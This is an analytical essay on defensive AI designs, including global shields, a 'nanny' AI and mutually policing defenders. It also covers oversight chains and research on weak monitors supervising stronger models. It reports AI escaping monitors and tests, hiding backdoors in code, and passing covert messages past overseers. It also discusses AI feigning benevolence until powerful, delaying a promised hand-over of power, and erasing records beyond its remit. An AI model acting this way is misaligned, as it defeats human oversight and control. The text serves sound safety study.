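Drexler's shield and the two guardians with the clearest designs differ in who holds authority, what the system watches, what it may do and how it ends.

| | Drexler's shield | Goertzel's nanny | Turchin's AI police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Built-in rules, with no daily orders from any government | The AI itself, following its preprogrammed goals | The government that has taken over the world |
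| Watches | Attacks | Everything people do, online and offline | Research and people that might lead to a catastrophe |
| May do | Stop an attack | Anything that serves its goals, unless a strong majority would object | What intelligence agencies do now, but everywhere |
| Ends | No set end | Hand-over within 200 years | No set end |

The shield lets people build dangerous things but blocks their use, whereas a guardian stops people from building them. A guardian therefore has to judge what people intend and what their research might lead to, which gives it far more opportunities for false alarms. It also needs an end date much more than the shield does, because the shield could run indefinitely without governing anyone if Drexler's limits held.

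### The risk of one government for everyone

Hanson's main objection is to world government in general. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says he has long worried that one might rot, commit "civilizational suicide" or decide to prevent the colonisation of the universe. If there are several independent governments, the others can survive a ruinous decision by one of them. The risk also grows over time. If a single authority had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of making a fatal decision (an invented figure), the chance over Goertzel's 200 years would be about 18 per cent.

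A defender could answer that separate governments can destroy the world through war, and that a single authority would remove that risk. An AI with fixed goals might also be steadier than human rulers, who can get caught up in a bad idea. But Hanson says he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. An incompetent government would do less damage if its goals were wrong. Fixing the guardian's goals would also preserve any mistakes its makers put in them.

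People who suffered under a bad guardian would have no way out. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that nobody could "vote with their feet" by leaving a world government. On the website Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian states have trouble lasting because they need reliable successors. As long as free countries exist, a totalitarian state must expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall behind. He therefore feared both world government and any technology that solves the succession problem. A guardian AI would have no rivals and would not grow old, so it would raise both concerns.

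Goertzel's safeguard is the rule against actions that a strong majority would oppose. But the AI has to estimate for itself what people would think of an action they haven't heard about, and the rule does little to protect a minority.

### Would it hand over power?

Goertzel's hand-over clause is a goal inside the AI, and nobody else would have the surveillance or the robots to enforce it. He saw no reason for the AI to abandon the goal, because he thought "power corrupts" was a claim about human psychology. Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems in general would tend to seek resources and power, but Goertzel thought this applied mainly to AIs competing with rough equals, and the nanny would have none.

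That deals with greed, but the nanny's goals could also conflict with each other. It must prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do its job, and a more intelligent AI is such a technology until the hand-over. If the nanny judged every possible successor to be unsafe, it could have a reason to delay even without wanting power. Goertzel suggested launching the nanny again if people were not ready after 200 years, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control. A date is easy to check but may come too early. A condition such as "when people know how to build a safe superintelligence" fits the purpose better, but the nanny would be the most capable judge of whether people had met it.

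He acknowledged that the nanny might misunderstand even its instruction to listen to criticism, so he wanted people to gain experience with it before giving it much power. That would catch some faults, but nobody can test in advance whether a system will give up control of the world. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it was too late to undo.

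### The race to build it

A guardian AI designed to stop every rival project threatens its rivals even before it is built. Turchin and colleagues note that if an AI built in the United States shut down one in China, international law might treat this as an act of war. A government that saw such a system coming might launch a nuclear strike to prevent it. Turchin and colleagues cite the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who thought that just building a doomsday bomb could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. The country building the guardian could also overestimate its lead and start a world war it couldn't win. Turchin's example is the late 1940s, when the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons but the Soviet Union hinted in 1947 that it also knew how to build them.

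Goertzel saw two ways to install the nanny. One party could do it without asking permission, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they ever have, which he expected to become easier as the dangers became obvious. He thought an open, international project would make it harder for the developers to add a secret command that made the nanny obey only them. He also expected the risk of torture to deter them, since rivals who suspected such a command would probably capture and torture them to get it. But that risk seems a better reason to hide the command than to leave it out.

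Turchin and colleagues discuss a joint project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its members would have less reason to attack one another, but countries that stayed outside would remain a problem, and they suggest bringing in these "rogue states" by force. They also say the opportunity may be passing because many large companies already have their own AI projects. They think a world government is unlikely to appear peacefully under current conditions, but that governments might give up their sovereignty after a computer virus devastated infrastructure or a self-improving AI failed spectacularly. That plan depends on a disaster that unites the world's governments but leaves them able to build the guardian.

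## The objection that a defensive AI must itself be made safe

Even if every government agreed to build a guardian AI together and nobody went to war over it, the AI might have the wrong goals, and it would then be the most powerful dangerous system in the world. A shield with much less authority raises the same worry if its AI is strong enough to beat the threats it faces.

The worry can be extended into an argument against shields in general. A shield has to be more powerful than the threats it faces, and a system that powerful is dangerous if it is misaligned, so it needs a guard that could stop it. That guard has to be more powerful than the shield, which makes it more dangerous still. It then needs a guard of its own, and however many guards the builders add, the strongest one is left unchecked.

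This objection, the guardian regress, depends heavily on the assumption that a guard must be stronger than whatever it guards, but that is false for some kinds of guarding.

### Joy's objection and Kurzweil's answer

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised the basic worry eleven years before Goertzel proposed his nanny. In the *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) wrote that Drexler's shield "would itself be extremely dangerous", because nothing could prevent it from "developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". Just as immune cells attack the body's own tissue in an autoimmune disease, the shield would mistake something that life depends on, such as soil bacteria, for a threat. Joy had tried and failed for twenty years to make computers as reliable as he wanted, and he thought people tend to overestimate their ability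 to design things.

Joy had another objection, which would apply even to a shield that never made a mistake. He quoted the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that a total defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so, but that the technology would also produce weapons far worse than missiles. Joy expected that developing shields against robots and engineered organisms would likewise have side effects at least as dangerous as the threats. This is a worry about misuse, and aligning the shield would not address it, because the people who built the shield would still know how to build the weapons.

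The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions about intelligent machines had alarmed Joy, answered him in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that nobody would choose to live without an immune system for fear of autoimmune disease, because they would die within weeks. He also expected a technological immune system to develop without a grand plan, through responses to each new threat, as defences against computer viruses had.

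Kurzweil was right that a dangerous defence can be worth having. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe without a shield, and the shield would prevent four out of five such catastrophes. By this measure, the shield is worth building if its own chance of causing a catastrophe is below 8 per cent. Neither Joy nor Kurzweil gave a reason to think the risk would fall on the side of that threshold that supports his view.

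The comparison with the body also makes a shield look better than it is. People meet germs every day, but nobody has yet built a dangerous replicator, so a shield switched on early would bring risks before it brought any benefit. A malfunctioning shield could damage the only biosphere we have, whereas an autoimmune disease harms one patient at a time. Antivirus software could improve by trial and error because its users could repair most of the damage when it went wrong, which may not be true of a shield.

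Joy himself proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. But he acknowledged that commercial and military work are hard to separate in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, so inspectors would need to check private companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce privacy. People would still have to guard against abuse by the inspectors, though an inspector can do less harm than a planetary shield.

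### How much of the alignment problem a nanny avoids

A reliably safe first defender would prevent the regress. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took this approach. Its researchers wanted to build "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motivations that stay the same while it improves itself. Muehlhauser and Salamon both worked there. According to LessWrong, they objected to Goertzel that a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI.

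Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had already explained why the builders' good intentions are not enough. His chapter on AI for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, drafted in 2007 (Yudkowsky 2007), distinguishes technical failure, in which the system does not work the way its builders think it does, from philosophical failure, in which the builders get what they aimed for but aimed for the wrong thing. A guardian could fail in either way. It might learn the wrong warning signs, or it might prevent all inventions in order to prevent the dangerous ones.

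Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. A shield could likewise pass its tests by learning the wrong thing, then fail when an attacker tried something new or when its owners connected it to weapons it had not controlled in testing.

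He held that engineers should assume an AI will have absolute power, and that the design is wrong if the AI would hurt people under that assumption. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore rejected adding a "conscience module" that constrains an AI against its own preferences. They wanted builders to find an AI that prefers to be friendly, and argued that such an AI would also want to stay friendly, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people.

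Yudkowsky and colleagues thought the builders of a defensive AI might be able to verify what it is trying to do. Nobody could have told by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might have revealed that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. It can therefore be easier to guarantee what a system is trying to do than to guarantee what will happen. This is harder with today's neural networks because they don't contain a search procedure that an engineer can simply read. Watching how the AI behaves is a poor substitute, since Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Someone therefore still has to check the defensive AI, at least before switching it on.

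Goertzel's best reply is that a nanny has a narrower job than a Friendly AI and would hardly change itself. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ben goertzel interviews michael anissimov* thought Goertzel had no grounds for being sure he could design a working nanny, but granted that it would probably take less understanding than a Friendly AI. Limiting self-modification could also remove a large risk. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that a self-improving AI might make a million successive changes to its code, and that every one would have to avoid catastrophe. Even if each change had only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent.

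The nanny AI also wouldn't need a complete theory of what is good for people. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought human values were extremely complicated and still improving, so an AI with the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a nanny that ruled for 200 years with fixed goals could have a milder form of that problem.

An AI with a narrow goal can also have a wide range of action. The hospital's agent had a very narrow goal when it erased the patient records. If it had only been able to disconnect computers, it could not have erased them, whatever its goal. Goertzel's nanny would have a limited purpose but would control the world's robots. Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim therefore seems about right for the nanny, but too strong for a device like Drexler's interceptor, which can only shoot at a mass launch.

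### Why a checker can be weaker than what it checks

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. A modest machine could therefore check the primes found by a far more capable one. Yudkowsky's chapter describes a similar arrangement in chip design, where engineers and a complex program construct a proof that a chip is correct and a simple program checks each step.

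Other work is nearly as hard to check as to do. A weak chess player usually can't tell whether a grandmaster's move is brilliant or a mistake until the game is nearly over.

Some of a shield's outputs would be easier to check than others. If it reports that a laboratory is growing a dangerous virus, inspectors can go and look. If it writes a repair for a security flaw, engineers can rerun the old attack to see whether it still works, though it is harder to be sure that the repair hides nothing malicious. A report of no threat is the hardest to check, because the only way to find out whether the shield missed a threat, or ignored one on purpose, is to search again with something that could have found it. A weak checker is therefore much better at catching false alarms than misses.

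Where checking is easier, each guard can be less capable than the system it checks, and the regress can end with a person. Suppose, for illustration, that a checker can be half as capable as the system it checks, and that the defender is 100 times as capable as a human. The first checker must be 50 times as capable as a human, the next 25 times, and so on through 12.5, 6.25, 3.1 and 1.6. A person can check the last of these, which makes seven levels of checking, six by AI systems and one by a human.

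The chain of checks can end, but it holds only if every level works. If there are seven checks, each 95 per cent reliable, and they fail independently, the chain holds with probability 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or about 70 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each check would have to be about 99.3 per cent reliable.

If each checker can be a fraction *r* as capable as what it checks, and the defender is *C* times as capable as a human, the chain needs log *C* / log(1/*r*) levels, rounded up. With checkers a tenth as capable, two levels are enough and the chain holds about 90 per cent of the time. If checkers must be nine-tenths as capable, the chain needs 44 levels and holds only about 10 per cent of the time. If they must be at least as capable, no chain can reach down to a human, and the regress argument is correct.

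### An experiment with weak guards and strong opponents

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to evade it. They then used the results to estimate how well nested scalable oversight would work, in which a trusted weak model or people oversee a somewhat stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one still.

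They rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the Houdini's rating is *d* points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

The Guard has a 50 per cent chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and about 9 per cent when Houdini leads by 400 points. The study measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Its hypothesis was that ability has no effect on a game below some minimum, then steadily improves play, and stops mattering once a model plays perfectly. Results from a simple counting game, which has a perfect strategy, roughly followed this pattern.

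The next four games resemble oversight more closely. In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) talk and vote to find the one killer among them. In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who hasn't seen the source text picks a side. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides harmful behaviour in a program that still passes its ordinary tests, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates events and decides whether the AI got out.

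The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, assuming the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | Who gains from greater general ability | Estimated success of nested oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge, but not the debaters | 51.7% |
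| Backdoor Code | Houdinis much more than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards, with little change for Houdinis | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The other figures are far below the 95 per cent that the illustration assumed for every step. A Guard must be rated about 510 points above the Houdini in a given game to win it 95 per cent of the time. A weaker model could have that advantage only if the Guard's task were much easier than the Houdini's.

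Engels and colleagues also found that adding guards doesn't always help. Each added step narrows the gap each Guard faces but adds another round that could be lost. In the simplest version of their model, if a Houdini beats a Guard of equal general ability, the best number of steps is one. When the Guard has the advantage at equal ability, intermediate guards can help a great deal. Choosing checks that are easy for the checker is therefore more useful than adding checkers.

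There are several reasons not to treat these percentages as forecasts for a real shield. Nobody ran the full chains. The researchers calculated the success rates from lines fitted to single games, assuming that the lines continue and the steps are independent. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and they were told to play the villain. The researchers also point out that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out, though OpenAI's models have since escaped a real test environment. The backdoor results don't necessarily mean that stronger models are better at hiding things either. Stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked, but the Guards were no worse at spotting the working ones.

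The estimates also apply only when the stronger system is trying to escape. Suppose the builders have reduced the chance of that to one in ten. With guards that stop it 10 per cent of the time, the overall risk is 9 per cent. With the 70 per cent chain from the illustration, the risk falls to 3 per cent. Yudkowsky's assumption of absolute power helps find faults in a design, but it leaves out this reduction, which anyone unsure whether the AI was aligned would want.

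### Threats of ordinary strength

A defender has to cope only with the attackers it is likely to meet, not with every threat that physics allows, and it may have help from prepared positions and people. If a defender ten times as capable as a human is enough, the chain in the illustration needs only four levels and holds about 81 per cent of the time.

This reply works best for threats such as malware from criminals or a pathogen from a small group. It helps much less against a hostile superintelligent AI, because the defender would have to be roughly as strong as the AI people feared. Goertzel and Turchin wanted guardians mainly to prevent such an AI from being built, which is easier than fighting one, but the guardians would have to find every project in time to stop it.

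Attackers also improve, so a defensive AI needs upgrades to keep up with them, and each new version has to be checked again. Engels and colleagues describe the cumulative risk with a half-life, the time after which the chance of having kept control falls to one half. With a 30 per cent chance of failure at each upgrade, the half-life is about two upgrades. At 5 per cent, it is between 13 and 14. A defender that needs a major upgrade every year would therefore need a failure rate far below 5 per cent per upgrade to be a sensible long-term arrangement.

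### People also need guarding

In 2001 Marlow, who later proposed the superswarm, wrote to a mailing list that it did not seem bright to create something smarter than people and then give it all the weapons. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that it seemed brighter than giving them to a human, because "We *know* what humans do with weapons." The regress also applies to human guards, since an army strong enough to defend a country is strong enough to seize it, and a second army to watch the first would raise the same problem.

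But human guards have weaknesses that make them easier to keep in check. Generals grow old, and a general who wants to seize power needs thousands of people to obey, any of whom might refuse. A misaligned AI that controlled its own robots wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, and every copy of it might have the same fault. People mostly cope with guards they can't fully trust by having others of similar strength who can resist them. A shield made of many defenders is based on the same idea.

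Yudkowsky's reply also assumes that somebody has to hold the weapons, which Joy wanted to avoid. Yudkowsky thought people would have to deal with AI more intelligent than themselves sooner or later. If nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive it and then survive AI, and a successful shield against nanotechnology wouldn't give them a Friendly AI. If AI came first, in his view, they would have only AI to survive. This argument favors building AI first only if hurrying doesn't make it much more likely to go wrong, which is the danger Goertzel's nanny was meant to avoid.

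The regress is a good objection to the view that an AI is safe because its job is to protect people. Its owners can't tell from the job whether the AI will do it as they intended, or what else it will do along the way. But the regress doesn't rule out a trustworthy defender, because a guard can sometimes be weaker than what it guards. A defender might need only a few reliable guards if people can easily check its actions and the threats it faces are not far beyond human ability. Nobody has yet shown that such guards exist for an AI with authority over the whole world.

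## The case for many defenders that police one another

If nobody can build a single defender worth trusting, several defenders of similar strength could watch one another. The Foresight Institute proposes this in *Defend Against Physical Threats: Multipolar Active Shields*, a chapter of a book by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson. In *Gaming the Future*, an updated version of the book, Duettmann (2024) argues that the dangers of the defence itself become easier to see when defenders monitor and check each other.

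### Two traps

The institute's writers want to avoid two disasters. One, which they call "small kills all", is that ever fewer people can cause ever more destruction. Building a nuclear bomb takes a large project and special materials. But the gene-editing tool CRISPR went from a major discovery to routine use by students within about a decade, and custom DNA is getting cheaper to make. The writers fear that someone who wants to destroy civilization will eventually have the means to do it.

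The obvious remedy, a central power strong enough to watch everyone, creates a danger of its own. Hanson worried that a world government's mistakes would affect everyone. Foresight Institute writers add that great power attracts people who want to abuse it, and that honest leaders would become targets for blackmail or capture.

The proposed answer is the multipolar shield, whose parts have separate owners and are "mutually suspicious". If one part goes rogue, the others must be able to gather enough force to stop it, so the design does not depend on any part being incorruptible.

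The model for defenders that police one another is the separation of powers. *Welcome New Players*, a later chapter of the Foresight Institute book, praises the US Constitution for giving officials no more power than their jobs require and setting institutions against each other. Robots, unlike officials, won't refuse a corrupt order unless someone designs them to. The chapter argues that building in this resistance will take longer, so governments will be tempted to deploy robots without it.

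### Monitoring that reveals almost nothing

The shield would have to watch small laboratories that use ordinary equipment. In an earlier paper, *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann compare three ways to do this. A government could watch everyone, but this tends to lead to abuse. Everyone could watch everyone else, as the writer David Brin has suggested, but this would destroy privacy even though it would restrain officials. They prefer the third, an automatic network with agreed tripwires.

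The researcher Ben Garfinkel compares security monitoring to a sniffer dog and sees no reason why it has to reveal more than the dog does. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, lets software do something similar. Some face-recognition systems already use it to report only whether a picture contains a suspect. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might let the network prove that a disclosure met the agreed criteria.

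The amount of privacy people would keep depends on the rate of false alarms. Suppose the network monitors a million laboratories, ten of which are making weapons. If it catches nearly all ten but also raises an alarm at one in every thousand innocent laboratories, it would expose about 1,000 innocent laboratories. If a company's invention leaked as a result, the company couldn't make it secret again.

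The US National Security Agency once had a prototype of such a system, ThinThread, started by William Binney, then a senior official there. It filtered the data it collected and automatically encrypted information about individuals, which it would decrypt only if a judge found probable cause to connect the person with serious crime. According to Peterson and colleagues, the programme ended just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without the filtering and encryption eventually replaced it.

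With ThinThread, the technology seems to have been less of an obstacle than getting the NSA to accept the limits. Even with the encryption, a lot would have depended on the judges, and the Foresight Institute notes that the court overseeing NSA surveillance approved almost all of the agency's requests.

Governments now have much stronger tools and little reason to restrict them. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes city-wide face recognition and "pre-crime" prediction systems that draw conclusions from huge amounts of data by methods outsiders can't inspect.

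AI could make encrypted monitoring more useful. A fixed filter finds only what its programmers described, but an AI agent might recognise a dangerous experiment that nobody had listed, without a person reading the laboratory's files. *Welcome New Players* acknowledges that computing on encrypted data at large scale would be prohibitively expensive for now.

Proponents also admit that defenders could not easily catch each other leaking data. The others can see one defender's robots attack somebody, but they can't see that defender secretly pass a file to its own police, because the network has to hide information to protect people. Engineers could split the decryption key so that, say, three of five defenders must cooperate to read anything. A single corrupt defender then couldn't leak data, but three together could, and the other two might never know.

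AI watchers could make leaks even harder to notice. *Welcome New Players* describes a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had damaging inside information about Microsoft it was not supposed to disclose. Asked for investment advice, it talked about clouds on the horizon. People found the answer cryptic, but another AI worked out the hidden warning and changed its advice. Two defenders' AI systems might use messages like this to cooperate against the other defenders.

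### Open rules and open weapons

The shield also needs an agreed definition of a threat. The Foresight Institute wants many experts to work this out in public, and it cites Robert Reid's proposal for scientists around the world to produce open "weather maps" of dangerous pathogens. It also hopes the rules can be written and tested early, since researchers will probably be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology long before anyone can make it. But attackers could study fixed rules, just as Drexler feared they would study fixed walls, so the owners would have to keep agreeing on changes.

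Even good rules fail if the sensors give false readings. The paper calls this the oracle problem and treats it as fairly low in urgency, since it becomes pressing only after everything else is solved. It suggests that blockchains, shared records that many computers keep and check, may offer lessons. Augur, a blockchain-based betting market, pays its users to report how events turned out.

False evidence is a bigger danger in a shield whose members police each other. A defender could fake readings from a rival's laboratory and get the other members to disarm the rival, even though it was innocent. To check the readings, the other members would need their own sensors in the rival's territory, which the rival might not allow.

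For enforcement, the institute proposes "Open Arms", under which everyone could inspect the design and software of the robots that enforce the rules. The US set a precedent when it decided to offer other nuclear powers its inventions for preventing unauthorised launches, because everyone benefits when nobody launches by mistake. Every machine able to kill would also carry a recorder like a police body camera, and its owner would publish the footage after a delay. The institute would accept a delay of twenty years at first and try to negotiate it down to five.

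Footage released after twenty years might deter officials who care about their reputation, but it wouldn't help other defenders stop an attack in progress. They would need to see the footage immediately, and armed forces would be reluctant to allow that. The comparison with blockchains has a similar weakness. When one computer on a blockchain reports a false payment, the others can ignore it, but defenders can't undo a drone strike.

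### Switching it on

A shield with many owners is safest if they all switch it on together. If one side finishes early, it could use its own version to disarm the others. Its rivals therefore have a reason to attack before that shield is ready, and the leader, expecting this, has a reason to hurry. Fear could start a war that nobody wants, which the institute calls a first-strike instability. Publishing the designs makes this worse because every side then knows what the others could build. Peterson and colleagues write, "We see no simple answer to this challenge."

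The leader would also have to choose restraint. Any government that could build a shield with privacy protections could build one without them. The NSA, for example, replaced ThinThread with a surveillance program that lacked its privacy protections. The Foresight Institute acknowledges that the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power to reach a balanced world. It hopes that defence pacts, trade and contacts between scientists would push governments to do so.

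Peterson and colleagues fear that the shield itself would be a permanent military takeover, which follows from their description of it. They say that a completed shield would have "an effective monopoly of force". It would have many owners but only one set of rules, and people who disliked the rules would have nowhere else to go. In *Iterate the Game*, the book's last chapter, Peterson and colleagues concede that proposing physical enforcement departs from their general view that cooperation should grow without a plan.

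They argue that automated surveillance and enforcement are coming anyway, so the alternative is a system without even minimal internal controls. This is a good reason to limit the systems governments are already building, but a much weaker reason to build a new worldwide network of armed robots.

### How equal the defenders must be

Mutual policing works only if the other defenders can actually defeat a rogue one. Suppose the rogue has a share *s* of the defenders' total strength, a fraction *h* of the remaining strength joins the fight, and an attacker needs *k* times the strength of whoever it attacks. The others can win only if *h*(1 − *s*) is at least *ks*, which means

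*s* ≤ *h* / (*h* + *k*)

If all the other members join the fight against a rogue and need no advantage in strength to win, they can beat one with up to half of the total strength. If the members attacking it must be three times as strong, the limit is a quarter. If they must be three times as strong and only half of the others' strength joins the fight, the limit is a seventh, so the shield would need at least seven equal members.

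The home-ground advantage that Drexler relied on therefore makes defenders harder to police. It also helps neighbours resist conquest by a rogue, but a rogue that can build a deadly pathogen at home could attack them without conquering them.

The condition must also hold for each kind of weapon separately. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* warns that an attacking AI could defeat the whole defence by winning in a single field, such as biology or computer security, if that were enough for a takeover. A defender with a tenth of the world's robots but by far the best biologists might be able to do this. The post also points out that defensive AI has to obey the law, while an attacker can ignore it.

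Sharing research could help keep defenders equal. Turchin and colleagues describe an "open net" of AI developers who exchange their results so that they stay ahead of any member that leaves to build something dangerous. They say this lead would last "for some time", probably long enough to stop the rogue member. They add that a dangerous AI might quickly kill everyone from one place, for instance with a very large nuclear bomb. They leave open whether the net would stay stable or end in war or a single dictatorship.

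Adding members would give each a smaller share of the total strength, but it also makes it more likely that one is careless. Turchin and colleagues cite work by Bostrom that found the overall risk of an AI race rises with the number of teams.

### Outgrowing a coalition

Fast AI progress could make one defender too strong without any fighting. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if AI can do most work, so that an economy can spend its output on more AI workers and grow faster as it gets bigger. If *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output and *c* sets the pace, its output after *t* years is

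*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *cY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

The essay adds that countries that trade freely with one another grow roughly like one large economy. A country can therefore outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output or the others fail to work together.

For example, if world output is 100 and *c* is 0.005 a year, an economy of 60 would initially grow 30 per cent a year, far faster than any large economy grows today. The table shows the leader's share of world output.

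| Year | Leader starts at 60%, rivals pool | Leader starts at 40%, rivals pool | Leader starts at 40%, four equal rivals don't pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 44% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% | 49% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% | 56% |

If military strength follows output and attackers need no more strength than defenders, a leader that starts with 60 per cent of output is already too strong to police. In the last column, the rivals start with a clear majority but lose it after just over two years because each grows separately. To keep up, they have to share their technology, which is difficult for defenders who are supposed to be suspicious of one another. They would also know that their chances were getting worse every year, which would give them a reason to strike early.

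These figures depend on a formula that cannot hold for long, since it gives infinite output for the economy of 60 after three years and four months. Forethought calls its argument tentative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

The essay's main reason to doubt that a leader could keep its lead is that countries that are behind can copy it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and foreign engineers can take apart any chip or robot they can buy. The essay concludes that a leader could stop the copying only with a large, coordinated effort, which might happen after a coup or if the United States and its allies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries.

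In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader objected that secrets would stop leaking once AI systems did the research, because no human would know them. The reader argued that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

If copying does keep defenders equal, it will also spread the technologies that let a few people kill everyone. Defenders could share only with each other, but each additional defender is another place a dangerous design might leak from.

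The defenders would also need to know how strong the others were. *Welcome New Players* suggests that developers could test their AI models privately and use encryption to share only the results. That might reveal a growing gap in strength without exposing how a model works, but a developer planning a takeover could leave its best model out of the tests.

### When help arrives too late

Mutual policing also requires the other defenders to arrive in time. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers an extreme case where people have settled other galaxies and help would take millions of years to arrive. It proposes sending a superintelligent AI with every colonising spacecraft. The AI would overpower any opposition in its settlement, but would enforce only a short code that bans things like seizing others' property and destroying the universe. Help could also arrive too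 late on Earth if a rogue could do its damage within hours.

The proposal gives up on mutual policing within each settlement, where people would live under a guardian they couldn't resist. The essay points out that identical guardians could all have the same bug, while many different designs would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. It says that no present government should have this kind of power, and that the proposal should probably be opposed without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code.

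## The case for building shields from bounded AI services

Every guardian and defender in these proposals has lasting authority and a standing goal of protecting people. Thirty years after *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that superhuman ability requires neither. His technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), described advanced AI as a large collection of separate systems that each perform a task. Engineers could build a shield from such systems, and no part of it would need a goal that outlasted its task.

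### General ability without a general agent

Drexler thought most writers on AI risk had borrowed too much from living things when they pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one agent that can do anything, rewrites itself to become more intelligent, and acts on the world to reach its goals. An animal exists continuously and learns from its own experience, but engineers usually train an AI system in one place, test it, and then run as many copies as customers need, and those copies may learn nothing while in use.

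Drexler expected AI to automate more and more of AI development, until a collection of AI systems could supply nearly any service people asked for, including developing new services. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. It would be as capable as an AGI and could improve as fast, but the improvement would happen in a research process, not inside an agent that was also acting on the world.

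In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that AI systems do what somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". His main example was a superhuman translator, which might know more history, chemistry and psychology than any person because that knowledge improves translations. It would still only take in one text, put out another and stop.

He had two reasons for thinking that greater intelligence would not give a service wider goals. The first was Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, including a small one that ends in ten minutes. The second was that optimization narrows a system, just as designing a car for racing makes it a poor bus. A service that developers optimize for quality and low cost should lose any activity that doesn't help with its task. That depends on what the developers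 measure. The EURISKO rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries got a top rating even though it was useless for designing fleets.

A forerunner of this idea is the "agoric" software that Drexler and Mark Miller proposed in 1988, named after the agora, the marketplace of an ancient Greek city. Its parts would trade services and computing resources with one another.

### Six services instead of one shield

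Suppose the threat is a microscopic replicator that spreads through rivers and reservoirs and doubles every hour. A single defensive agent would monitor the water, identify the replicator, and invent and release something to destroy it. The table divides the same work among six services, with illustrative durations.

| Service | Input | Output | Duration | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
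| Sensing | Water at fixed stations | A report of any particle that is copying itself | A minute per sample | Choose where to look, or send anything but reports |
| Identification | One report and a catalogue of known replicators | The best match and its probability, or "unknown" | Ten minutes | Order any action |
| Countermeasure design | A description of one replicator and a list of things to leave unharmed | Several designs, with their expected side effects | A month | Build anything, or learn whether an attack is under way |
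| Independent testing | One design, built in a sealed laboratory | A record of what it destroyed and what it harmed | Two months | Change the design, or communicate with the design service |
| Authorization | The match, the test record and the mandate | A permit for one countermeasure, place and dose, with an expiry time, or a refusal | Minutes for a known replicator, hours for a new one | Change the mandate, or hold any stock |
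| Release | A valid permit | The permitted dose and a report | Six hours | Act without a permit, or make more stock |

The limits in the last column come mostly from the connections between services. The design service cannot release anything because no link runs from it to the tanks. Drexler thought engineers could control a system this way without understanding its internal workings, by deciding what information and computing power it receives and whether it can change. This approach suits today's neural networks better than Goertzel's plan for an AI with an explicit list of goals does.

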